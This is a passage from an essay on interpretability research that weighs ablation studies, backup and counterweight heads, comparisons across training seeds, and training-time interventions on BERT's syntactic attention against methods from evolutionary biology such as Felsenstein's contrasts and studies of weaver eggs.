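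The same procedure gave a different result for DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of the model. Its top five heads had a difference of 0.492 nats, which no random set of heads matched. Without the test for specificity, a researcher would have reported "copying heads" in both models. Sums are an awkward comparison task, though, because neither model can do them, and Huang tried no other. Huang also ablated heads only with zeros, so spoofing may account for part of the 0.412 nats.

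### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

These checks make a positive result more trustworthy. A negative result is harder to interpret, because the rest of the network may make up for the missing component.

The best-known case comes from a 2022 study of GPT-2 small by Kevin Wang and colleagues. They asked how the model completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Three of the attention heads they identified, called "name movers", copy the right name to the output. When researchers remove these three, other heads, which Wang and colleagues called "backup name movers", copy the name instead.

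Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured this takeover in *Conditional Co-Ablation* using the margin, the model's raw score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. Removing all three name movers lowered the margin only from 2.57 to 2.29, which means the right name went from about 13 times as probable as the wrong one to about 10 times. Meanwhile, the direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers removed the name movers but held the backups at their original activity, the margin fell by a further 0.57, so the backups' response did preserve some of the behaviour.

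McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found something similar in a much larger model, with 7 billion parameters, as it completed factual statements. They measured how much each layer directly raised the score of the model's preferred word, and how far that score fell when they ablated the layer. For most layers, the score fell by less than the layer had directly contributed, although one would expect it to fall by more, since an ablation can also disrupt later layers. In one example, they ablated the attention heads of layer 18, and the heads of layer 20 contributed more than before. Some later layers of neurons, which had been lowering the preferred word's score, also lowered it less.

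Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, can make backups useful. McGrath and colleagues' model was trained without dropout, so damage during training does not explain its backups. If a backup head did nothing until another head failed, it would not affect the loss while that head worked, and gradient descent would not strengthen it. Either the backup is useful on other texts, where the main heads do little, or it already does something when the network is intact.

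Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda studied self-repair more systematically in 2024 and concluded that it was noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism. They attributed part of it to normalisation, in which the network divides its running total of activity by that total's overall size before passing it to a layer. If an ablation reduces the size from 5 to 3, a contribution of 3 from another component counts as 1 instead of 0.6, even though that component's output has not changed. They also found neurons that counteract an earlier head's output, and do so less when that head is ablated.

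Normalisation can't explain most of the growth in the backup name movers' effect. When Gong and colleagues held the divisor at its original value, about 80% of that growth remained.

### Opposition that was already there

An ordinary ablation compares only two conditions, so it cannot distinguish a component that switches on in an emergency from one that always responds in proportion to its input. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, varied the size of the change instead. They gave four language models (7 to 9 billion parameters) pairs of true and false statements that differed in a single detail, and asked for a verdict. In each model, one or two neurons, which the researchers called the core, accounted for just over half of the effect of the statement's truth on the verdict.

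They described every replacement of the core's activity as a dose:

*λ* = 2(*m* − *v*)/Δ

Here *v* is the replacement value, *m* is the midpoint between the neuron's activity on the two statements, and Δ is its activity on the other statement minus its activity on this one. A dose of +1 leaves the neuron's activity unchanged, 0 removes the difference in its activity between the true and false statements, and −1 gives it the activity it has on the other statement.

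On a text with an open bracket, the bracket head's activity is 4 and the matched text gives 2, so *m* is 3 and Δ is −2. Replacing the activity with the mean gives a dose of 0, but zero ablation gives a dose of −3. On a text without an open bracket, Δ is +2 and zero ablation gives a dose of +3. Zero ablation therefore triples the head's signal on both texts, and also reverses it on the first, instead of removing it. Mean ablation can also fail to remove the signal, because the midpoint varies from pair to pair. Ahmad and colleagues found that it gave doses as large as 5.1 on pairs whose two activities were close together.

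They then measured how units in later layers responded. These units were mostly neurons, along with some directions in the output of attention heads. For each unit, the researchers replaced its activity with the value it would have on the other statement, at the same dose to the core, and recorded how much of the margin for the right verdict disappeared. That amount is the unit's contribution. Between doses of +1 and −1, it roughly followed a straight line:

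contribution = own + *γλ*

"Own" is what the unit contributes when the core carries no signal about truth, and *γ* is how strongly the unit's contribution depends on that signal. A unit with a negative *γ* is a counterweight, because the core's signal makes it push against the right verdict. A unit with a positive *γ* is a relay, which passes the signal on.

For one neuron in Google's Gemma model, the fitted line for true statements was −0.33 − 0.73*λ*. The neuron lowers the margin by about 1.06 in the intact network, where the dose *λ* is 1, but by only 0.33 when the dose is 0. A researcher who only removed the core's signal would see the neuron's contribution rise by 0.73 and might conclude that it was compensating for the loss. Ahmad and colleagues instead interpret the neuron as having opposed the core all along, with its opposition weakening as the signal that drove it weakened. At a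 dose of −1, the line gives +0.40, so the neuron supports the original verdict. It resembles component B of the cancelling pair, except that its output changes when its input does.

Of the 81 later units they tested, 68 depended measurably on the core, and 52 of these were counterweights. They fitted the lines to doses of +1, 0 and −1, then ran new experiments at +½ and −½. The lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variation at the new doses, depending on the model. They could also partly predict how strongly a unit depended on the core by comparing the core's output weights with the unit's input weights. They could not tell from this comparison whether the unit was a counterweight or a relay, but it is further evidence that the dependence exists before any ablation. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response in the units they checked.

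They repeated the test on the name-copying heads of GPT-2 small. Ten of these heads are in layers after the name movers, and seven of the ten followed the law, all as counterweights. The strongest by far, with a *γ* of −0.89, was a head that other researchers had already found to suppress whatever word the model is about to predict.

### The limits of the dose experiments

Ahmad and colleagues chose units whose output weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so their counts of 52 counterweights and 16 relays are weak evidence of how common either is in a whole network. They also studied only one kind of question, and only the first word of the answer.

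The evidence for a straight line is weaker than the percentages make it seem, because the new doses lay between the doses used to fit the line. Joining neighbouring measurements with straight segments predicted the new results with about a quarter of the fitted line's squared error, and a curve through the three original points did better still. The response is therefore smooth and roughly proportional to the dose, but slightly curved. It levels off beyond a dose of −1, where the line no longer applies.

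The researchers also concede that a component could be inactive in the intact network and switch on only after an ablation. But a component that has no effect in the intact network may still be active. If "own" is +0.2 and *γ* is −0.2, the component contributes nothing at a dose of 1 and 0.2 at a dose of 0, although it responds to the core at every dose. If a component really did switch on only after an ablation, its contribution would stay flat as the signal weakened and then rise suddenly.

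In concurrent work, Gong and colleagues describe the backup name movers as dormant, but two of their results fit Ahmad and colleagues' reading better. Together, the backups contributed 0.57 to the margin before any ablation, and their response grew step by step as the researchers removed more name movers. But there were only three heads to remove, so the steps are too coarse to rule out that an individual backup switches on all at once.

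If the counterweight reading is right, self-repair is a side effect of opposition, much as the sound of the heart is a side effect of pumping. But this doesn't explain how the opposition arose. Without evidence from training, it would be another just-so story to say that training produced counterweights because they stop the model from becoming overconfident.

### Components that change one another's effects

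The effect of removing a component can depend on what the other components are doing. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can distort the usual measurements. Researchers often run a network on a normal text and an altered one, then swap one component's activity between the runs. They can insert the altered activity into the normal run to measure how much is lost, or insert the normal activity into the altered run to measure how much that component restores by itself.

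Suppose the output is 1 if the model matches a bracket and 0 if it fails. If either of two heads can do the job alone, disrupting one costs nothing, but restoring one brings the output from 0 to 1. If both heads are necessary, disrupting one costs 1, while restoring one achieves nothing. The loss from disruption minus the gain from restoration is the interaction:

interaction = *Y*(both) − *Y*(only this head) − *Y*(only the rest) + *Y*(neither)

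Here *Y* is the output, and the brackets show which parts have their normal activity. The interaction is −1 for the two interchangeable heads and +1 for the two that work only together. It is 0 only if the effects of the head and of everything else are additive.

In GPT-2 small, restoring one of the name mover heads alone raised the margin by 2.575, more than restoring any other head. Disrupting it alone lowered the margin by only 0.294. Heads that detect repeated names showed the opposite pattern, because what they detect is useful only if later heads act on it. A researcher using only one of these measurements would therefore miss part of the mechanism.

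How much the two measurements disagree depends on the texts. When the two texts differed only in whether a noun was singular or plural, the measurements ranked the heads of GPT-2 small almost identically, with a correlation of 0.996. When the altered text contained three new names, the correlation was 0.509, and in the next larger GPT-2 model it was 0.15. Small differences between texts allow little interaction. Researchers also test their methods on artificial networks built from short programs whose workings they know. Of 129 such networks, 99 had no interactions, so a method that does well on them may still fail on a real model.

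Groups of components also interact. Replacing the activity of the 26 heads in the name-copying circuit lowered the margin by 4.75, but doing the same to all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads help while the circuit works but push the model towards the wrong name once it is gone, so replacing their activity too recovers some of the margin. This effect can't be predicted by adding up the effects of single ablations.

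Vaidyanathan and colleagues also checked whether backup heads become more important when the name movers are removed. Three of the four backups that most resemble name movers had almost the same effect with or without them, so these heads contribute to the same answer but do not respond to the removal. Another backup lowered the margin by 0.36 in the intact network and raised it by 0.24 after the removal. Ahmad and colleagues had found that, among the backups, this head depended most on the name movers, while the two unresponsive heads that they could test depended on them little or not at all. Two quite different methods therefore both indicate that "backup" covers heads that do similar work in parallel as well as heads that stop opposing the answer once the name movers are removed.

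Researchers can look for backup components by ablating a known component and measuring which others become more important. Gong and colleagues did this for every attention head in GPT-2 small. Given a known backup and another head chosen at random, their method ranks the backup higher 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examines only the intact network. The method did less well in twelve other tests, which covered four kinds of heads. Its scores correlated positively with how much each head compensated for the ablation in eleven of them, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

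### The claims that ablation can support

Ablation is the strongest test available for the current-effect claim. It changes one component in an otherwise identical network, so any difference in the output must come from the ablation. Researchers can also rule out most alternative explanations. They can use optimal ablation to limit the harm from abnormal values, and ablate random sets of heads for comparison to see whether the effect is unusually large. Testing a second task, preferably one the model can do, shows whether the effect is specific to brackets.

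A small effect is much weaker evidence against the claim, as the name mover with a loss of 0.294 shows. Before concluding that the bracket head plays no part in processing brackets, a researcher would have to restore it alone in a disrupted network and remove it together with the heads that might compensate for its removal.

With matched texts, the same experiments can support the correlation claim. If replacing the head's activity with its activity on a matched text without an open bracket changes the output, the activity must differ between the two texts. Zero ablation cannot show this difference. A head with the same activity on every text carries no information, but later layers may have come to depend on that constant, so replacing it with zero could do great damage. Optimal ablation would do no damage, because the best constant is the one the head already produces.

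Ablation does not support the origin or maintenance claim, because its results depend only on the finished weights and the chosen texts, not on how training produced those weights.

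## Comparing many independently trained networks

Biologists can rarely watch a trait evolve, so they compare species. If a trait serves a purpose, it should be common in lineages that need it and rare in others. Mayr's fleas fit this pattern, because unrelated fleas on the same kind of host have similar bristles. Interpretability researchers can make a similar comparison by training many networks and checking which components appear in each.

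### Related species are not separate evidence

In 1985 the biologist Joseph Felsenstein pointed out a flaw in many such comparisons. Suppose 40 bird species fall into two groups of 20 close relatives. Every species in one group has parasites and lays speckled eggs, while every species in the other has no parasites and lays plain eggs. A standard test would treat the species as 40 independent observations and find a very strong correlation. But each group may have inherited its egg pattern from a single ancestor. The difference would then have evolved only once, and any other difference between the two ancestors could explain it.

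Felsenstein's remedy was to compare changes instead of species. The difference between two sister species reflects only what happened after they split. If a trait drifts at random, the variance of that difference grows in proportion to the time the two have spent apart, so one divides by its square root:

contrast = (*x*₁ − *x*₂) / √(*t*₁ + *t*₂)

Here *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the trait's values in the two species, and *t*₁ and *t*₂ are the lengths of their branches since the split. Repeating this at every fork in the family tree turns 40 species into 39 independent contrasts. In the example, all 38 contrasts within the groups are zero, and only the one between the groups is not.

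### The prinia's egg

According to Saphra, European scientists at first assumed from casual observation that the individual markings on the tawny-flanked prinia's eggs were camouflage. In 1918 the naturalist Charles Swynnerton argued that the markings work like a signature, which lets the bird pick out a cuckoo finch's egg.

The two explanations lead to different predictions. Camouflaged eggs must match their surroundings, so neighbours in the same habitat have no reason to lay different eggs. A signature works best when the eggs in a clutch look alike but differ from other females' eggs.

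Saphra cites two comparisons as evidence for the signature explanation. The parasites' preferred hosts lay eggs with more individual markings than other nesting birds do, and eggs are more elaborate in Africa and Australia, where parasitism has a longer history, than in Europe. The second comparison is weak evidence because there are few continents and the birds on each share ancestors and a climate. Saphra also wrongly counts North America as free of birds that always lay in others' nests, since its cowbirds do so.

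The best evidence comes from island populations of village weavers rather than from prinias. In Africa, the diederik cuckoo lays eggs that mimic the weaver's. In *Evolution of bird eggs in the absence of cuckoo parasitism* (2005), the biologist David Lahti studied weavers that people had introduced to two islands without cuckoos, Hispaniola and Mauritius. On both islands, eggs now vary more within a clutch and less between females than in the African populations the birds came from. A small founding group could explain why eggs vary less between females, but it less easily explains why they vary more within a clutch. The cuckoo hypothesis predicts both changes, and both occurred in two separate introductions.

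The same birds also show how such comparisons can mislead. Island weavers reject foreign eggs less often, but Lahti (2006), in *Persistence of Egg Recognition in the Absence of Cuckoo Brood Parasitism*, found no significant decline in their ability to recognise them after allowing for the changes in the eggs. Hispaniola's weavers had lived without parasites for at least two centuries before a cowbird arrived in the 1970s, according to *Egg rejection behavior in a population exposed to parasitism* (2008), so a trait can last long after it is needed.

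The island eggs also became a more intense blue-green. Losing the cuckoos does not by itself explain why the color changed in that direction, but sunlight might. *Population Differentiation and Rapid Evolution of Egg Color* (Lahti, 2008) compared two African populations and found that eggs were a more intense blue-green where the nesting climate was sunnier. This second comparison was necessary because moving to an island changes more than one condition, and their effects had to be separated.

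### What different seeds share

Two networks with different seeds have no common ancestor, because each starts from its own random weights. Researchers therefore avoid Felsenstein's problem and can create as many lineages as they can train. But the runs usually share an architecture and a training text, and sometimes the order of that text. Anything these shared conditions make inevitable will appear in every run.

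Trott, in *How a model got its weights*, describes a comparison of Pythia language models that differed only in their starting weights. The models' predictions quickly became similar, then drifted apart, and later slowly became similar again, mainly in the larger models. Trott suspects that the early agreement comes from simple statistics such as how common each word is, which would mean that the networks agree because they were trained on the same text.

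Independently trained networks can also do the same thing with different components. *Start Making Sense(s)* compared nine seeds of the 14-million-parameter Pythia model at 154 checkpoints each. In sentences such as "She liked the marinated lamb", it measured each head's attention from "lamb" to "marinated", the word that shows which sense of "lamb" is meant. In every seed, this attention changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of 143,000. But the head with the strongest attention was in layer 3 in about half of the seeds and in layer 4 in the rest.

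It is less clear what these heads have in common. When the researchers reworded the main model's test sentences to use phrases like "friendly sort of lamb", the head with the strongest attention now attended mainly to "of", the word just before the noun. Another head in the same layer still attended to "friendly". The comparison of seeds used only the original sentences, in which the informative word always comes just before the noun, so a head that always attends to the previous word would have recurred just as reliably.

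Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, compared models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They tracked the models on four tasks over 300 billion tokens of training, including the task that GPT-2 small solves with name movers. At each checkpoint they looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance. Individual heads joined and left these circuits during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began to copy names after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion, while other heads took over.

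The steps of the computation were more stable. For each of three steps in the name task, Tigges and colleagues measured the effect of disrupting the heads that carry it out, as a share of the effect of disrupting every head that could contribute. The share was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that act directly on the answer. Other parts of the computation could still have differed, because they scored only the steps they had identified in the 160-million-parameter model. Larger models also used a type of head that this model's circuit lacked.

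Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, conclude from such results that one numbered neuron is the wrong level of description, and that a theory should describe what stays the same across runs. That is good advice for someone who wants general laws, but knowing that a part is stable does not explain why it is there. Tigges and colleagues note that all their models came from one family with the same architecture and training setup, so they cannot tell how far their results generalise.

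### Bracket heads in 270 networks

The comparative method works better when the networks differ in behaviour. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small networks to judge strings of round brackets. Every training string was either properly nested, like "(())", or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, like "(()". A network could judge all of them correctly by checking the nesting or just by counting brackets. To find out which rule each network followed, the researchers tested it on 1,000 strings such as "())(", which have equal numbers of each bracket but are badly nested.

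The networks had one to three layers, two or four heads per layer, and one of three levels of weight decay. For each of the 18 combinations, the researchers trained 15 networks, using five sets of starting weights and three orders of the data. All 270 reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the familiar kinds.

A string breaks the nesting rule at any position where, counting from the left, there have been more closing brackets than opening ones. In "())(" this happens at the third symbol. Li and colleagues looked for heads whose attention separated such positions from the others on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both kinds of position. Among the two- and three-layer networks, 96% of those with such a head rejected most of the badly nested strings, and 68% of those that rejected most of these strings had such a head.

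A version of Felsenstein's problem also applies here, because networks with the same settings are like closely related species. One-layer networks never learned the nesting rule and never had these heads, so differences in depth could make the two correlate. The researchers therefore tried to predict which held-out networks had learned the rule. They measured how often a randomly chosen network that had learned it ranked above a randomly chosen one that had not, where guessing would score 0.5.

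| Information used for the prediction | Networks held back at random | A whole combination of depth and weight decay held back |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of the head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| The network's settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The settings predicted well only when the researchers had already seen other networks with the same depth and weight decay. The heads remained informative under new settings, so they carry information the settings do not.

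Even so, some of the heads that predicted the nesting rule worked against it. The researchers made every head attend equally to all earlier symbols. Networks with one type of head, which always attends to the violations, then accepted badly nested strings more often, as expected if that head helps enforce nesting. Networks with another type, whose focus depends on how the string ends, rejected them more often. Both types predicted the nesting rule about equally well. Li and colleagues conjecture that the second type is a spandrel, or that it malfunctions on unfamiliar strings.

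Neither result shows why the heads developed during training. The badly nested strings were not in the training data, so the heads' effect on them cannot have shaped the weights. On familiar strings, equalising the attention reduced accuracy by only 0.6% on average. But the loss can change even when accuracy barely does, so the heads may still have been useful during training.

Li and colleagues also studied 79 language models that turned statements into questions and differed essentially only in their seeds. To turn "My dog who doesn't sing does dance" into a question, a model has to move "does" to the front, not "doesn't". A head that attends to the main clause's auxiliary verb appeared in 59 of the models. Based on the reported rates, about 45 of those 59 followed the grammatical rule on unfamiliar sentences, compared with about 8 of the 20 without the head. But ablating the heads changed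 performance on unfamiliar sentences by less than one percentage point on average, and all 59 models stayed perfect on familiar ones. Self-repair may have hidden an effect, but without evidence of that, the head has no demonstrated use.

A correlation across seeds may also be absent. Saphra reports none for the grammatical heads of 25 BERT-style models, perhaps because the seeds differ too little.

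### Fine-tuned networks with a common ancestor

Fine-tuning takes a network trained on general text and trains it further on a particular task. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, fine-tuned many networks from a single copy of BERT. The random seed determined only the starting weights of a new output layer and the order of the examples. A component found in all of these networks may come from BERT, in which case its repeated appearance counts as one observation.

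Their differences are more informative. In one task, the networks judged whether one sentence follows from another. Some tended to say yes whenever the two sentences contained the same words, and so would infer "The dog was scared by the cat" from "The dog scared the cat". To see how the networks were related, the researchers mixed the weights of two at a time:

*θ* = *αθ*_A + (1 − *α*)*θ*_B

*α* runs from 0 to 1. At each point they compared the loss of the mixture with the same weighted average of the two networks' losses. If both networks have a loss of 0.4 and the worst mixture has a loss of 0.7, the barrier between them is 0.3. They used the highest barrier on any stretch of the line as their measure of distance.

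The networks fell into two clusters, with low barriers inside each and higher ones between them. Networks in the smaller cluster relied on which words the sentences shared, while those in the larger one were sensitive to grammatical structure. The networks had therefore learned two strategies despite sharing a task, architecture and ancestor. Averaging over all the seeds would hide the difference between these strategies, and a component that matters in one cluster may be useless in the other.

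### Why by-products recur

Suppose that a bracket head appears in all nine of nine seeds. One can then be 95% confident that it would appear in at least about 72% of further runs, because a rarer component would turn up nine times in a row less than one time in twenty. This makes it unlikely that the head is an accident of one set of starting weights. Whether it is evidence of a purpose depends on how often a by-product would recur:

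odds after = odds before × *P*(recurs if it has the purpose) / *P*(recurs if it is a by-product)

If the architecture makes the by-product inevitable, both probabilities are close to 1, and the odds hardly change.

The cancelling pair, for example, appears in every seed even though no network needs it, because training without weight decay leaves *a* and *b* equal and opposite unless they start exactly equal.

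Li and colleagues found a regularity of this kind in real networks. Of their 30 one-layer networks without weight decay, 18 judged badly nested strings by the first symbol alone. This shortcut would fail on half of the unbalanced strings in training, and the networks did not rely on it for familiar strings. The researchers suspect it is left over from early training. None of the 60 one-layer networks with weight decay used it, which fits that explanation. We therefore learn more from the effect of weight decay than from the shortcut's recurrence in 18 networks.

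The architecture can also favour one rule over another that fits the data equally well. Li and colleagues trained LSTMs, an older type of network that reads one symbol at a time, and none learned to judge by counting. By contrast, 66 of the 270 transformers judged every badly nested string by the count.

A component such as an attention head may have a function in one network even if it doesn't recur in others, because those networks may do the same work differently. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) shows that networks with many different attention patterns can reach a nearly optimal loss on bracket languages.

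### Varying the need

To separate a purpose from a by-product, researchers can remove the need, as happened with the weavers on the islands. Biderman and colleagues cite a study by Tian Qin and others that varied the grammatical complexity of the training data. The mixture determined whether networks learned hierarchical rules or surface shortcuts. To test the bracket head, researchers could scatter the brackets at random through the training text while keeping their number the same. An open bracket would then be almost no help in predicting what comes next. Scattering the brackets, the quotation marks, both or neither gives four kinds of text.

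| What the network can usefully track in training | If training builds the head for brackets | If training builds the head for quotation marks | If the architecture produces the head anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets and quotation marks | Head appears | Head appears | Head appears |
| Brackets only | Head appears | No head | Head appears |
| Quotation marks only | No head | Head appears | Head appears |
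| Neither | No head | No head | Head appears |

Researchers would train several networks, each from a different random seed, on each kind of text. They would then test them all on the same ordinary code, looking in any layer for a head whose activity follows open brackets. Using more seeds makes the result for each kind of text more reliable, but it does not add new kinds of text. Scattering the brackets also disturbs other patterns, such as the link between brackets and indentation. Training more networks on text with only the indentation disturbed would show whether that matters, much as comparing sunny and less sunny parts of Africa did for egg colour.

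Networks have an advantage over weavers here because a new network starts from random weights and cannot inherit a bracket head from ancestors that needed one. If a network trained on scattered brackets lacks the head, this supports the origin claim. To test the maintenance claim, researchers can take a network that already has the head and continue training it on the scattered text. Like the weavers' egg recognition, the head might survive for a long time without being useful.

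The design cannot distinguish a component that matches brackets from one that is a side effect of the matching. If another component matches the brackets and the head only copies its output, both will disappear when brackets in the training text are no longer predictable. To tell them apart, a researcher has to keep the training text the same and suppress one of the two components during training.

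## Following and altering training

Researchers can distinguish an attention head that matches brackets from one that only copies that head's output by tracking when each forms during training, or by preventing one of them from forming.

Checkpoints show the order of events. If the copying head first becomes active 5,000 steps after the loss on closing brackets has fallen, it did not cause the fall. If the head forms just before the loss falls, it may have caused the fall, but another change, such as an earlier layer starting to mark open brackets, could have caused both.

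A training intervention can test whether the head helped the network learn to match brackets. Researchers train the network twice from the same seed on the same text, and in one run they keep the head from forming. If the network learns to match brackets just as well and as fast without the head, the head wasn't needed. If it learns more slowly or not at all, the head probably helped. Ablating the head after training can't test this, because the rest of the network has already developed with the head in place.

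The conclusion also depends on when researchers suppress the component:

| When researchers suppress the component | What lasting harm would suggest |
|---|---|
| Throughout training | The network needed it at some point |
| Only at the beginning | Later development built on it |
| Only from a late checkpoint onwards | The network still relies on it and can't replace it by further training |

Biologists do similar work in experimental evolution, letting organisms with short generations evolve in the laboratory. Richard Lenski's group has grown twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* since 1988. It regularly freezes samples, which work like checkpoints because the bacteria grow again when thawed. After about 31,500 generations, one population began to feed on citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't do when oxygen is present. When the group restarted evolution from the frozen samples,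 only bacteria from generation 20,000 or later evolved the ability again. An earlier mutation had probably made it possible for the ability to evolve, but didn't let the bacteria use citrate on its own.

### Syntactic heads in finished models

Heads that seem to follow grammar are the best-studied case in language models. In "the bird builds ugly nests", "nests" is the object of "builds", and "ugly" describes "nests". In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) tested whether BERT's 144 attention heads pick out such links. For each word, they treated the word a head attended to most as that head's guess, then checked the guesses against newspaper text that linguists had annotated.

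One head linked objects to their verbs correctly 86.8% of the time, compared with 40.0% for always choosing the word two places to the left. For words like "the", the best head scored 94.3%, compared with 51.7% for always choosing the next word. But for compound nouns, the best head scored 70.4%, almost the same as the 70.2% for always choosing the next word. No single head did well across all relations. Htut, Phang and Bordia (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, also found heads that tracked single relations, but none that analysed whole sentences significantly better than a trivial rule.

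Clark and colleagues also compared BERT with a null network, which kept the trained embeddings but had random weights in every layer above them. They trained a probe to find the links using the attention of all the heads together, along with information about the words. The probe found 77% of the links in BERT but only 30% in the null network. The pattern therefore came from training, which is good evidence for the correlation claim. They did not claim that the model always uses these heads.

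The evidence from pruning, which removes heads permanently, comes from a different kind of model. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, studied translation models with 48 heads in the part that reads the source sentence. They multiplied each head's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1, and continued training with a penalty for open gates:

loss = translation loss + *λ* × (expected number of open gates)

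A head stays only if it improves the translations enough to outweigh the penalty. Closing 38 of the 48 gates lowered the model's score by 0.15 points from about 30 on BLEU, a measure of how closely translations match human ones. Heads that followed a grammatical relation or attended to a neighbouring word were among the last removed.

Saphra cites this experiment in her argument about vestigial heads, but the rest of the encoder could adapt while the gates closed and removed heads. Some heads that had attended to neighbouring words began to track grammatical relations as well. The experiment therefore shows which heads remain when a translation model is trained to use fewer, and it provides no direct evidence about BERT.

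Voita and colleagues also trained new models from scratch using only the heads left in the pruned models. The smallest new model scored 28.41, while the pruned model with the same heads scored 28.90. Heads that a trained model no longer needs may therefore still help during training.

### Watching BERT learn grammar

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) tested whether BERT's syntactic heads matter for its command of grammar. They needed one score for the heads and another for the command of grammar. To score the heads, they guessed grammatical links in the same way as Clark and colleagues, chose the best head for each grammatical relation, and calculated the share of all links that these heads got right. Researchers call this the unlabeled attachment score, but I will call it the syntax score.

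For grammar, they used BLiMP, a collection of 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. One sentence in each pair is grammatical, such as "These patients do respect themselves", and the other is not, such as "These patients do respect himself". BERT predicts hidden words from the words on both sides, so the researchers hid each word in turn and added up the results:

score = log *P*(word 1 | the other words) + log *P*(word 2 | the other words) + …

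The model is right if the grammatical sentence gets the higher score, and guessing would be right half the time.

Across the 25 BERT-style models with different seeds, the syntax score had no significant correlation with either the loss or the grammar score. The paper reports R² values of −2821 and −317. These cannot be squared correlations, which lie between 0 and 1, so we can't tell from them how weak the relationships were.

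Chen and colleagues then trained three new models and followed them through 300,000 steps. In each, the loss dropped steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. The syntax score shot up at the start of this period and levelled off, and then the grammar score jumped. To date each jump, the researchers looked for the step *t* at which a score *f* accelerated most:

[*f*(*t* + Δ) − *f*(*t*)] − [*f*(*t*) − *f*(*t* − Δ)]

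Here Δ is a fixed number of steps. If a score is 10%, 12% and 40% at three checkpoints in a row, the value at the middle checkpoint is 28 − 2 = 26.

The scoring method can create a jump. A small increase in a head's attention to the right word can change its score from wrong to right if that attention was just below its attention to a wrong word. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using the amount of attention on the right word and the relative probability of the grammatical sentence, and both measures still jumped. The jumps also remained when they measured training progress by how far the weights had moved instead of by the number of training steps.

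The order fits the idea that BERT's grammar depends on its syntactic heads. But other things in the network also changed around step 20,000, and any of them could have caused the gain in grammar.

### Suppressing and promoting the heads

To test the idea, Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss, known as a regularizer:

*L* = *L*(prediction) + *λ* × (sum of *γ* over all grammatically linked pairs of words)

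For each pair, *γ* is the highest attention from the first word to the second in any head, plus the highest in the other direction. If one head puts 0.9 of its attention for "nests" on "builds", and another puts 0.3 of its attention for "builds" on "nests", *γ* is 1.2. Training penalises this attention when *λ* is positive and rewards it when *λ* is negative. Because *γ* uses the highest value over all heads, the researchers don't have to know in advance which head will specialise.

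They trained three models for each condition:

| Syntactic attention | Loss at 100,000 steps | Grammar score at 100,000 steps | Loss at 300,000 steps | Grammar score at 300,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% | 1.55 | 75% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 1.76 | 62% |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 2.17 | 77% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 1.55 | 76% |

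The models with permanent suppression never showed the jump in grammar. Chen and colleagues conclude that syntactic attention is necessary for handling complex grammar, but the figures support a weaker claim. The suppressed models still did better than chance, and their deficit in grammar was a little under two standard errors at both points. Chen and colleagues also note that a model eventually develops other ways to represent some of what it would have learned.

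The timing is more persuasive. When the researchers promoted syntactic attention, it jumped earlier in training, and so did grammatical ability. The jump in grammar came after the jump in attention no matter how they shifted the latter. A third change that followed its own schedule would not have moved with the attention heads, so it would not explain why the jump in grammar did.

The loss is harder to interpret because it rose whether the researchers suppressed syntactic attention or promoted it. Any strong extra term forces training to optimize two objectives at once, so a higher loss under suppression does not by itself show that the heads were useful. The grammar score is better evidence because it fell under suppression but not under promotion.

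### The effect of a brief delay

The suppressed models' loss began to fall sharply at about 6,000 steps, much earlier than in ordinary training, and for a while these models outperformed ordinarily trained ones. They first got better at predicting words from long stretches of text, and their attention to a word depended less on how near it was. Chen and colleagues infer that syntactic attention competes with another useful strategy that draws on words from across the text.

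If so, holding back syntactic attention for a short time might help. Suppressing it for 3,000 steps slightly lowered the loss at 100,000 steps, and made the jump in the syntax score earlier and larger. By 300,000 steps the advantage had disappeared. The researchers chose 3,000 steps because that setting had the lowest test loss at 100,000 steps, so the small early gain is probably an overestimate. Huang measured top-ranked heads on fresh examples to avoid the same problem.

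Longer suppression did lasting harm. When the researchers lifted the penalty well after the early drop in the loss had begun, the syntax score never jumped. The models did worst when the researchers lifted it during that drop. The effect of an intervention can therefore depend as much on when it ends as on what it suppresses.

### Why the results seemed to disagree

Suppressing syntactic attention hurts grammar, even though models with more of it are no better at grammar. Both findings can hold because all 25 models had developed syntactic attention and differed only in how much. If grammar improved only until the syntax score reached 40%, and every model scored between 45% and 55%, the correlation would be zero, yet pushing the score down to 20% would do great harm. One of Chen and colleagues' results fits this explanation. In the models with promoted syntactic attention, grammar jumped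 before the syntax score had levelled off, so a moderate amount may be enough.

Clark and colleagues inspected BERT and showed that its attention matches grammatical links. Voita and colleagues pruned translation models and showed that attention heads of this kind remain. Neither result implies that a model with more syntactic attention should have better grammar.

The heads could still be vestigial in the finished model, as Saphra suggests. A network under permanent suppression lacks them both early and late in training, so the harm could come entirely from the early stage. To find out whether a trained BERT still needs its syntactic heads, researchers would have to let them form and start the penalty late, as others have done with image networks.

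### Neurons that respond to one class

A common measure of how strongly a neuron in an image classifier favours one class of picture, such as cats, is

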